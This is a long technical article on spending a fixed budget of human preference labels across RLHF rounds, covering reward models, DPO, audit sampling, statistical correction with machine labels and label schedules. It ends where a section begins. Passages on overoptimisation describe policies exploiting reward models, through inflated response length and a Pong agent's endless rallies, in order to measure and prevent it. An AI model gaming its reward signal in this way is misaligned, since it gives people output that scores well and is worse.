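# Spending a limited budget of human preference labels across rounds of training

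## How training in rounds uses human labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. For language models, a person usually reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each such judgement is a preference label. Developers use these labels when most people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write a rule for one, as when judging the tone of an apology or the usefulness of a summary.

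Training takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then scores whatever the model being trained writes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this works with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Their annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

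### The loop

Developers often repeat the process several times. One cycle is a round, and for a language model it runs as follows.

1. The current model, called the policy, writes two or more responses to each of a set of prompts. In the first round the policy is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples.
2. People compare pairs of these responses and record which is better.
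3. The developer fits the reward model to the labels.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it writes responses with higher scores. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the model it started as.
5. The new policy writes fresh responses, and the next round begins.

As a running example, suppose a developer can pay for 20,000 human comparisons, with one label each, and plans four rounds. The developer holds out 2,000 to check the reward model and trains on the other 18,000. If they are divided evenly, each round gets 4,500 training labels.

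### From comparisons to scores

A label records only which response won. To get a score out of it, developers generally assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_0$ to $y_1$ is

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big)}$$

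If two responses have scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so a score has no meaning on its own.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the favourite and 1.31 otherwise. Labels that contradict the model's prediction therefore affect the fit most, whether the model was wrong or the annotator was careless.

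Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It defines a response's score by how much likelier the policy has become to write it, compared with a frozen reference copy of the model. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to the prompt, and $q(y)$ the probability that the reference copy writes it. The score is then

$$s(y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

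and the loss for a label on which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so this is the Bradley–Terry model with a different score, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift. Steps 3 and 4 of the loop become one step, but training still needs labels. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an iterated version in which each round still samples from the latest policy, sends a selection of pairs to an annotator and trains on the answers.

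### Why labels lose value

Each label compares two particular responses. The reward model generalises from these to similar responses, but it becomes less reliable as responses differ more from the labelled ones. Policy training then produces responses that differ in this way.

Suppose the first policy writes answers of 100 to 300 words, and annotators tend to prefer the longer ones because they leave less out. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, so training pushes the policy to write 400 words, then 600, then 900. The score keeps rising, even though no annotator has compared answers of that length and people might find many of them padded. These answers are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike the examples the reward model was trained on. When the score rises while true quality falls, researchers call it overoptimisation.

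The obvious remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's own responses, called on-policy labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of 1,000 prompts each. They used a large fixed reward model in place of human labellers, so they could measure "true" quality throughout. They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. In the first round, true quality fell sharply to below zero on their scale once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same divergence under every method they compared for combining data.

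One of those methods trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000 labels. It avoided the collapse with no more labels than the first round used, which suggests that freshness matters as well as quantity. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked even better, so old labels keep some of their value. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), and the labels came from a simulated annotator, so they lacked the inconsistency that comes from people getting tired or changing their minds. The direction of the result probably carries over to human labels, but quality may well collapse at a different point.

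Strictly, "on-policy" responses are those produced by the current policy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), people who work with preference data often use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. These responses are easier to obtain, but using them allows some of the drift just described.

### Human anchoring

Even if every human label kept its full value, a fixed set of labels would make up a shrinking share of what the policy learns from. This happens in two ways.

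The first is the reuse of labels from earlier rounds. If the developer with 18,000 training labels spreads them evenly across rounds and pools each round's labels with the earlier ones, labels on the latest policy's responses make up the whole pool in round one, half in round two, a third in round three and a quarter in round four.

The second is dilution by synthetic labels, which come from a model instead of a person. They are so cheap that even a small share of the budget buys a large share of the data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) calculates the mix when human data costs about 130 times as much as synthetic data. If 90% of the budget goes to human data and 10% to synthetic, the developer gets 14.4 synthetic examples for every human one. With the 18,000 human labels, that would mean roughly 260,000 synthetic ones, and people would have supplied about 6%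 of the total. The developer would have to spend 99% of the money on human data to get nearly equal amounts of each.

The important quantity in each round is human anchoring, which is how closely the training signal still agrees with fresh human judgement of the current policy's outputs. The human share is a poor guide to it. A reward model trained only on human labels can be badly wrong about the current policy if the labels are old, while one trained mostly on synthetic labels may still agree with people rather well. A developer can measure anchoring only by having people judge some of the current policy's outputs, which is what the 2,000 reserved comparisons are for.

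Anchoring is limited because people disagree, and no reward model can match every grader when they do. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that its human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference data, mostly on prompts that are subjective, difficult or obscure.

A harder objection is that a label may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot from cues in the question, especially on matters of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right, a reward model can agree closely with the labels and still be a poor guide to what people want. Fresh labels would not fix this, though they would still show when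 the reward model has stopped matching the annotators' judgments.

Anyone with a fixed label budget therefore has three decisions to make. The first is how many labels to buy in each round (the schedule). The second is which comparisons to show people, since the policy can produce far more pairs than anyone can read. The third is whether to label the remaining pairs with a language model acting as judge, label them with the reward model itself, or leave them unlabeled.

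### What a label costs

Published prices for one human comparison differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Source | Cost per human comparison | 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 | $2,000–14,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $26,000 |
| Lambert | about $1 to over $10 | $20,000 to over $200,000 |

The lowest prices come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built a large open preference dataset at Skywork AI. The middle figure is older than it looks because Banerjee and colleagues derived it from a 2022 data collection that cost at least $60,000. It covers only annotators' pay. Lambert gives the widest range, as of 2026, and puts the cost of a label from a frontier AI model at under one cent.

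Much of the spread comes from reading time. Christiano and colleagues' annotators needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips. At Skywork, a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long responses to deliberately hard questions. Making 20,000 comparisons takes 22 hours at four seconds each, but more than 2,300 hours at 419 seconds each.

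Developers who want reliable labels also pay several people to judge each pair. For NVIDIA's open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged every pair independently. The team kept the three judgements that agreed best and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. At three to five judgements per pair, 20,000 judgements would cover between 4,000 and about 6,700 pairs.

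Human labels take weeks to collect, so a developer cannot get fresh ones as soon as the reward model starts to fail. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 20,000 would take seven to ten weeks. Lambert writes that developers who buy from a vendor typically get weekly batches over about six weeks, and that a contract of around $500,000 counts as small. Vendors book their workforces weeks ahead, and developers discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

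### What developers disclose

Companies once openly described collecting labels weekly. Yang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work and Meta's 2023 work as examples of training on human labels that arrived in weekly batches. Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the most detail. The company gathered about 1.4 million comparisons, roughly seventy times the budget in the running example, and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Meta said it went back to annotators before each new version because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the new model's outputs. It also held out 1,000 examples from each batch as a test set.

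Reports from 2025 and 2026 shift attention from new human labels to reusing old ones. Apple's report mentions "a large volume" of preference data without giving a count, and describes using rule-based checks as the reward for mathematics. The reward model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and part of a public collection of votes by chatbot users. It then made every comparison during reinforcement learning, with 16 for each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 per training step. Nine steps required 18,432 comparisons, more than the 18,000 human labels in the running example.

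*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same dataset to train a new model, so the human labels predate the policy they helped train. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF is a separate stage after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds "newly collected preference data", but it is unclear from its description of the training blend whether people or models supplied the labels.

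*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses no new human annotation. Its developers took prompts from an older human preference dataset, ignored the labels, and scored the policy's responses with an open reward model from another company, Skywork. Human judgement reaches the policy only through that reward model, which Skywork trained on comparisons of other models' outputs.

The largest developers may still be buying labels. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that the industry regards human data as a major competitive advantage, which would explain why developers disclose so little about it.

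## Setting labels aside to check agreement with people

The first labels to budget are the ones that measure agreement with people. Without them, a developer who tries a new schedule or a new rule for selecting comparisons cannot tell whether it worked. Accuracy on labels from earlier rounds is no substitute, because a reward model can predict existing labels well and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimisation produces, as Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

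Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much accuracy a judge can lose as the outputs it judges change. They trained AI judges on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, that older, weaker models gave to hard mathematics problems, then tested them on pairs from newer, stronger models. All nine combinations of judge and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges were picking correct answers, so the losses may be larger or smaller where the better answer depends on people's tastes.

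### Drawing the audit sample

The 2,000 comparisons reserved in the running example allow 500 per round. They form the audit sample. Once reinforcement learning has produced a new policy, the developer takes these steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from a pool that stays the same in every round, and have the new policy write two responses to each.
2. Show people each pair in random order, without scores, and record which response they pick.
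3. Score the same pairs with the reward model that trained the policy, and count how often the response people picked gets the higher score. That share is the agreement rate.
4. Keep the pairs and their labels out of training.

An AI judge that supplies training labels needs the same check.

The audit's prompt pool has to stay fixed because harder prompts can lower agreement on their own. Meta made its prompts more complex as the model improved over six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That makes sense for training, but in an audit the resulting drop in agreement would look like a failing reward model.

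Changing the judge causes the same confusion. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change the scores of identical responses, and that a newer release is not reliably a better judge. A developer who upgrades the judge between rounds should test both versions against the same audit labels.

Public test sets are larger, but a reward model that does well on them may still misjudge responses from the policy it has just trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses 16,038 human comparisons, enough to measure a 70% agreement rate to within 0.7 points, but the responses come from 20 popular chatbots.

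### What 500 labels can show

If the reward model agrees with people on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn comparisons, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 labels and 70% agreement, the margin of error is ±4.0 points. A change between two rounds includes the sampling error of both, so it must exceed about 5.7 points (4.0 times $\sqrt{2}$) to be distinguished from chance.

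| Audit labels per round | 95% interval at 70% agreement | Change between rounds needed to show | Labels left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±5.7 points | 8.0 points | 19,000 |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | 5.7 points | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 4.0 points | 16,000 |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points | 2.8 points | 12,000 |

Even with 500 labels, an audit will detect a 5.7-point fall in agreement only about half the time. The fall has to be about 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. Of the nine losses that Singh and colleagues measured, only the largest exceeds 5.7 points. An audit of this size can catch a reward model whose agreement with people has fallen sharply, but it will usually miss a gradual decline from one round to the next. Comparing the first round with the last gives small losses more time to add up.

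The agreement rate also does not show the direction of the errors. At 70% agreement, the reward model and the annotators disagree on 150 of 500 pairs. Suppose the reward model scored the longer response higher in 110 of those and the shorter one higher in 40. If it favoured length no more than people do, the split would be close to 75–75. With this split, it favours the longer response 14 points more often than people do (70 extra cases out of 500), and the policy will learn to exploit that. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's average score by as much as 10 points if all its errors point the same way. It is therefore worth sorting the disagreements by length, formatting and topic before accepting an agreement rate.

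### How high agreement can go

Whether 70% is good depends on how often people agree with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so more careful annotators would not remove most of them. Standard reward models matched individual annotators' choices 64–68% of the time.

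People often call human–human agreement the ceiling for a reward model, but the true ceiling can be higher. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. A model that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In general, if two people agree on a share $h$ of pairs, the best possible model agrees with one person on a share between

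$$h \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}$$

Apple's graders disagreed on 20–30% of their data, so $h$ is about 75%. The ceiling then ranges from 75%, if people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, to about 85%, if they split about 85 to 15 on every pair. A reward model at 70% agreement is therefore 5 to 15 points below the ceiling.

To estimate $h$, the developer has a second person label some of the audit pairs. These labels come out of the same budget, so 500 labels could cover 400 pairs, with a second label on 100 of them. Covering 400 pairs instead of 500 widens the interval on the agreement rate from ±4.0 to ±4.5 points, and the 100 second labels measure $h$ only to within about 8.5 points per round. Pooling four rounds would halve that error, but only if $h$ stays constant, and it may not. *Llama 2* reports that over 14 weekly batches, the share of pairs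 that annotators found nearly equal rose dramatically, because the improving model more often wrote two good responses. Agreement can fall for that reason even if the reward model has not gotten worse.

The reward model's confidence can't replace the second opinions. When Zhang and colleagues used small score gaps from standard reward models to identify the pairs that divided people, the results were slightly worse than chance. An AI judge was no better. On one dataset, it picked a winner for 74% of the divisive pairs and 73% of the pairs people agreed on.

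### Why hard comparisons give the wrong answer

Agreement computed from the training labels instead of a separate audit will be too low if the developer chose those comparisons because the reward model was uncertain about them, even if there are thousands of labels.

Suppose the current policy has produced 1,000 comparisons. The reward model is confident about 800 and would agree with people on 75% of those. It is uncertain about the other 200 and would agree on 50%. True agreement is (600 + 100) / 1,000, or 70%. Now suppose the developer sends people 100 comparisons from each group, which is one in eight of the first group and half of the second.

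| | Confident | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in the pool | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1/8 | 1/2 | |
| Comparisons labelled | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Agreements found | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Weight per label | 8 | 2 | |
| Weighted agreements | 600 | 100 | 700 |

The raw agreement rate is 125 out of 200, or 62.5%. The error also changes whenever the selection rule or the mix of hard cases changes, so a developer could see a false trend between rounds.

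Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias. Each label counts as many times as the number of comparisons it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of selection. If $a_i$ is 1 when the reward model agrees with the person on comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is that comparison's chance of selection, and the pool holds $N$ comparisons, the estimate is

$$\hat A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\frac{a_i}{\pi_i}$$

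In the example, this gives 700 / 1,000, the correct 70%. The estimate is less precise, though, because a few heavily weighted labels dominate the sum. By a standard approximation, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ for weights $w$, these 200 labels give about the same precision as 147 drawn at random.

Weighting works only if every comparison had some chance of being selected and the developer recorded that chance. Many selection rules take only the top-ranked comparisons, which gives all the others a probability of zero. If the developer had labelled only the 200 uncertain comparisons, measured agreement would have been 50%, and no weights could have corrected it. Collecting labels in rounds makes weighting harder, because each round's selections depend on earlier answers. Liu, Shi and Sun describe valid inference from such data as a largely open problem. Measuring agreement on a separate random sample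 avoids this problem.

### Stretching human labels with machine labels

The reward model can score any number of pairs at almost no cost. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use such predictions without inheriting their bias. The method averages the model's scores over a large set, then corrects that average by the error measured on a small set that people have also labelled.

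Take the question of how often people prefer the longer of two responses from the current policy. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the person chose the longer response in pair $i$ and 0 if not, and let $f_i$ be the reward model's answer to the same question. With $n$ pairs labelled by people and $N$ more scored only by the reward model, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

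Suppose the reward model favoured the longer response in 68% of the 500 audit pairs and people favoured it in 54%, which is the 14-point gap from before. If the reward model favours the longer response in 66% of another 20,000 pairs, we estimate that people would favour it in 66 − 14 = 52% of them.

The correction makes the estimate unbiased however poor the reward model is, provided the labelled pairs are a random draw. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that the method fails when they are not. Being unbiased does not make it more precise, though. The 95% interval is

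$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the reward model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its answers. Human labels alone give $\pm1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2_y/n}$. When $N$ is large, the method therefore saves labels only if the machine's errors vary less than the human answers do. In the example they vary more. The interval is ±4.7 points with the 20,000 machine labels and ±4.4 without them.

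A later version called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving the machine labels less weight when they correlate poorly with the human ones. How much it can help depends on this correlation, $\rho$. Dorner and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no judgements on a random sample, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, however many machine labels it uses. If people and the reward model each favour the longer response half the time, the effective number for 500 human labels is at most the following.

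| Agreement with people | Correlation | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 595 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 781 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 980 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,389 |

If the human ceiling is about 85%, the last row is unattainable and the best possible saving is a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues find the same limit in a different way, for any judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. When they used GPT-4 in place of expert raters to evaluate six chatbots, the possible saving was below a factor of two for every chatbot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that corrected machine labels are better than human labels alone only under some conditions, mainly when the judge is accurate and the true rate is near 50%.

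PPI++ also has to estimate the correlation from the human labels, and with few labels, errors in that estimate can make the result worse than using the human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. They recommend splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight for the other, because using the same labels to set the weight and compute the estimate produces intervals that are too narrow. Splitting raises the threshold to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, which is 0.06 with 500 labels but 0.35 with 20, close to the 0.4 in the example. The method is therefore fairly safe for a whole audit sample but risky for a small slice of it, such as the medical prompts.

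### Choosing which comparisons to audit

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine machine predictions with inverse-probability weights. Their method sends people the cases in which the prediction is most likely to be wrong. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if a person labels pair $i$ and 0 if not. Over a pool of $N$ pairs the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-f_i)\right)$$

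When all the chances of selection are equal, this reduces to prediction-powered inference. The estimate is most precise when each $\pi_i$ is proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the statistics of missing data to reach similar advice, and shows how to calculate in advance how many human and machine ratings a study needs.

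Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey about approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election. The method needed over 85% fewer labels than an estimate from human answers alone. Most of this saving came from using predictions, since choosing whom to ask saved only about 25% compared with asking people at random and using the same predictions. Facts such as party affiliation probably predict political approval far better than a reward model predicts a close choice between two responses, so the saving in a preference audit is likely to be smaller.

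Favoring uncertain pairs may do almost nothing to improve a measurement of agreement. In the pool of 1,000, the odds are 50–50 for uncertain pairs and 75–25 for confident ones, so the confident pairs are nearly as hard to predict. The ideal rule would select uncertain pairs only about 15% more often than confident ones. The example lost precision because it selected them four times as often.

Under overoptimisation, the reward model may be confident about the responses that exploit it, so a rule based on its uncertainty would select very few of them for people to label. The estimate would still be unbiased, but it would depend on a few labels with very large weights. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing their rule with uniform random selection, in equal parts by default in the version that updates as labels arrive. Plain random sampling is the better default for an audit, which exists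 largely to catch confident mistakes.

### Are audit labels wasted?

Setting aside 2,000 labels to check agreement means that a tenth of the human budget doesn't train the model. Training on those labels would give the model 11% more data, which might help a little, but the developer would have no way of knowing whether it had, or whether the other 18,000 were well spent. The developer can also treat a fall in agreement as a signal to buy more labels for the next round. A developer who still finds 500 labels too many for an audit can use 250, but will then detect only changes of 8 points or more.

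One version of Zrnic and Candès's method updates its predictions as labels come in. It uses each label to measure the current model before using it to help train the next one. As a compromise, a developer could likewise move each round's audit labels into the training pool once the agreement rate is known. This is statistically sound because no model is tested on labels it has already learned from.

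As long as the audit labels stay out of training, the developer can use them to test every later reward model. Testing two reward models on the same 500 labels gives a more precise comparison than testing them on different labels, because chance variation in the sample affects both models alike. If the two models disagree on 60 of the 500 pairs, the difference between their agreement rates has an interval of about ±3.0 points, compared with ±5.7 for separate samples. This is the most sensitive test available for whether the latest batch of training labels improved the reward model, so it is better to keep the audit sample out of training until the last round is over.

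After that, the developer can train on all 2,000 labels. They cover a random sample of outputs from four successive policies, so they are a good addition to the reward model's training data for the next project. They would be less useful for DPO. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward models on all its preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. Any model trained on these labels needs a new audit sample.

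## Early or late labels in the experiments

With the audit sample set aside, the developer in the running example has 18,000 labels to spread over four rounds. The argument for using them early is that the first reward model shapes the first policy, which generates the responses that people judge next, so a poor start can harm every later round. The argument for saving them is that early labels become outdated, because the fourth policy may generate responses quite unlike the first one's.

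Suppose the developer trains each reward model on all the labels collected so far. The table compares an even split with splits in the ratios 4:3:2:1 and 1:2:3:4.

| Schedule | Labels bought in each round | Labels available to each round's reward model | Fresh labels in the last round's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 7,200 / 5,400 / 3,600 / 1,800 | 7,200 / 12,600 / 16,200 / 18,000 | 10% |
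| Even | 4,500 / 4,500 / 4,500 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 9,000 / 13,500 / 18,000 | 25% |
| Increasing | 1,800 / 3,600 / 5,400 / 7,200 | 1,800 / 5,400 / 10,800 / 18,000 | 40% |

The decreasing schedule gives the first reward model four times as many labels as the increasing schedule does, but it gives the last reward model only a quarter as many labels on the current policy's responses.

### Buying every label at the start

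The best-supported finding about timing is that a developer should not collect all the labels before training begins. Christiano and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their method one at a time. The full method collected comparisons between clips throughout training, but one variant collected them all at the beginning, before the agent had learned to play. They ran this variant five times on each robot task with 700 simulated labels, and three times on each Atari game with 5,000.

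The variant did poorly. As the agent changed, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

The failure would probably be milder for a chatbot, because a language model that already follows instructions is a better source of comparisons than an untrained game player. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B. They trained one model on 30,000 pairs in a single round and another on 5,000 pairs in each of three rounds. The three-round model won more often with half as many labels, but it also had an advantage unrelated to timing. The researchers had kept only the pairs whose two responses the model scored most similarly, and they credit that filtering for the result.

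In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model supplies labels and people correct the hardest ones. Spreading the human labels over several iterations improved results by up to 4.2% by the fourth iteration, compared with buying them all at once. It remained unclear whether smaller batches would help further. The comparisons came from two existing datasets, so the gain probably did not come from keeping the labels current as the policy changed. A more likely explanation is that each batch of corrections improved the reward model, which was then used to select better examples for people to label next. A developer would therefore have some reason to buy labels in batches even if the policy did not change.

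### Letting the label rate fall

In their full method, Christiano and colleagues collected most labels early but never stopped collecting them, a practice they called label annealing. After $T$ frames of training, they collected labels at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{c}{T+c}$$

where $c$ was 2 million frames for the robots and 5 million for the Atari games. The rate halves by the time $T$ reaches $c$. Much later in training, it halves again each time the length of training doubles. Adding up the rate over a run of $T_{\text{end}}$ frames gives the share of these labels that annotators have supplied by frame $T$:

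$$\frac{\ln(1+T/c)}{\ln(1+T_{\text{end}}/c)}$$

In an Atari run of 50 million frames, 52% of the labels fall in the first quarter of training, 22% in the second, 15% in the third and 11% in the last.

Annotators had already labelled an initial batch of comparisons between clips from an untrained agent. The batch contained 500 comparisons for each Atari game and a quarter of the total for each robot task. In the Atari games, the reward model was trained on this batch before the agent began to learn. Otherwise the agent might have learned bad behaviour from an untrained reward model and been unable to unlearn it.

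Christiano and colleagues combined the two arguments about timing to justify annealing. They wanted a reward model that was good from the start but could also adapt as the agent reached new situations. For Atari, they also guarded against stale labels by training the reward model on only the latest 3,000, so that new labels would carry enough weight. With 5,500 labels in all, they would have dropped the earliest 2,500 by the end, and on the schedule above those would date from roughly the first 8 million frames.

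None of their ablations used an even label rate, so the experiments do not show that annealing beats spreading the same labels evenly. The human contractors also worked at uneven rates, so their labels followed the schedule only loosely. One contractor's deviation from the schedule caused irregular progress in training a hopping robot. On most Atari games, human labels performed about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only matched 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers suspected that uneven labelling was part of the cause, since it can concentrate labels on a narrow set of situations.

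Decreasing schedules remain in use. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) requests feedback most often at the start, partly to offset the reward network's random initialization. It later spaces the requests out so that the agent has time to adapt to each new reward model, which makes the next comparisons more informative. Random initialization is a weaker reason for early labels in language models, because their reward models usually start from a pretrained network. Giving the agent time to adapt requires longer gaps between rounds, which a developer can add without changing the number of labels per round.

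### Schedules compared at equal totals

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, compared even, decreasing and increasing schedules. Their benchmark consists of simulated robot tasks, such as walking and pressing a button, and a program answers each comparison. In the schedule test, the program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. All three schedules used the same total number of comparisons. The first batch was twice as large in the decreasing schedule as in the even one, and half as large in the increasing one. They ran each schedule ten times.

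Neither uneven schedule gave a big gain in most of the tasks. Lee and colleagues described both as less effective than the even schedule.

The experiments used PEBBLE, a learning method that may have made timing matter less than it otherwise would. Before asking for any labels, the agent practises reaching varied situations, so even the earliest comparisons show a range of behaviour. PEBBLE also rescores all the agent's stored experience each time the reward model changes, which limits the harm from early mistakes. The simulated annotator made no errors. These features weaken both arguments about timing, so the small differences may not carry over to a method without them.

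An even schedule can also be less even than it looks. If comparisons come from a pool that grows during training, early behaviour spends longer in the pool and collects more labels. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) works out the size of this effect. With pairs drawn at random and a constant labelling rate, the expected number of labels on a pair is proportional to

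$$\frac{n_{\max}}{m-1}-1$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the number of attempts in the pool at the end and $m$ is the position, in order of arrival, of the later attempt in the pair. With 100 attempts, a pair completed by the 11th can expect nine times as many labels as a pair completed by the 51st. To even this out, the labelling rate has to rise during training.

Lee and colleagues also drew comparisons from stored experience, so their even schedule probably already favoured early behaviour. If a language model developer samples every pair from the current policy, an even schedule puts relatively more labels on late behaviour than it did in the robot experiments.

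Yang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on a language model. They started with a Llama 3 8B model already trained on written examples and then with one round of DPO on existing preference data. They trained it for three more rounds on 30,000 new instructions, comparing three ways of dividing the instructions among the rounds. For each instruction, the policy generated eight responses, and the researchers chose the pair with the closest scores. PairRM, a public reward model, labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. The table gives the final models' win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of test prompts, judged first by PairRM and then by GPT-4.

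| Instructions in each round | Win rate, judged by PairRM | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 / 10,000 / 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000 / 10,000 / 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the decreasing schedule is slightly better than the even one and much better than the increasing one. They suggest the reason is compounding, since the quality of later data depends on the policy trained earlier.

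The numbers are too close to support such a firm ranking. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so the largest gap, 1.44 points, is about 12 prompts. The decreasing and even schedules differ by about three prompts according to GPT-4 and one according to PairRM, and the two judges disagree on which schedule is ahead. If each prompt were a simple win or loss and the models' results were independent, a gap near these win rates would have to exceed about 3.3 points to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison is more precise than that because every model answered the same prompts, but the researchers give no error bars to show by how much. Variation between training runs would add more noise.

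Both judges rank the increasing schedule last. But they judged the same three models, so their agreement is not two independent results, and chance alone would put that schedule last one time in three.

The number of labels each schedule used is also unclear. The researchers say each model trained on 30,000 instances, but the selection method they describe keeps only half of the pairs, which would mean 15,000 labels. The comparison between schedules is fair in either case.

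Each round of this experiment trained on that round's labels alone, so early labels could affect later rounds only through the policy they had produced. In the running example, each reward model trains on the pooled labels from all rounds so far, so a first-round label helps train all four reward models and a last-round label only one. Pooling gives early labels an extra advantage that Yang and colleagues' test could not measure.

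### Whether old labels go stale and early mistakes last

Wolf and colleagues collected the same number of labels in every round, so their experiments cannot show which schedules work better. The experiments do test the two assumptions behind the arguments.

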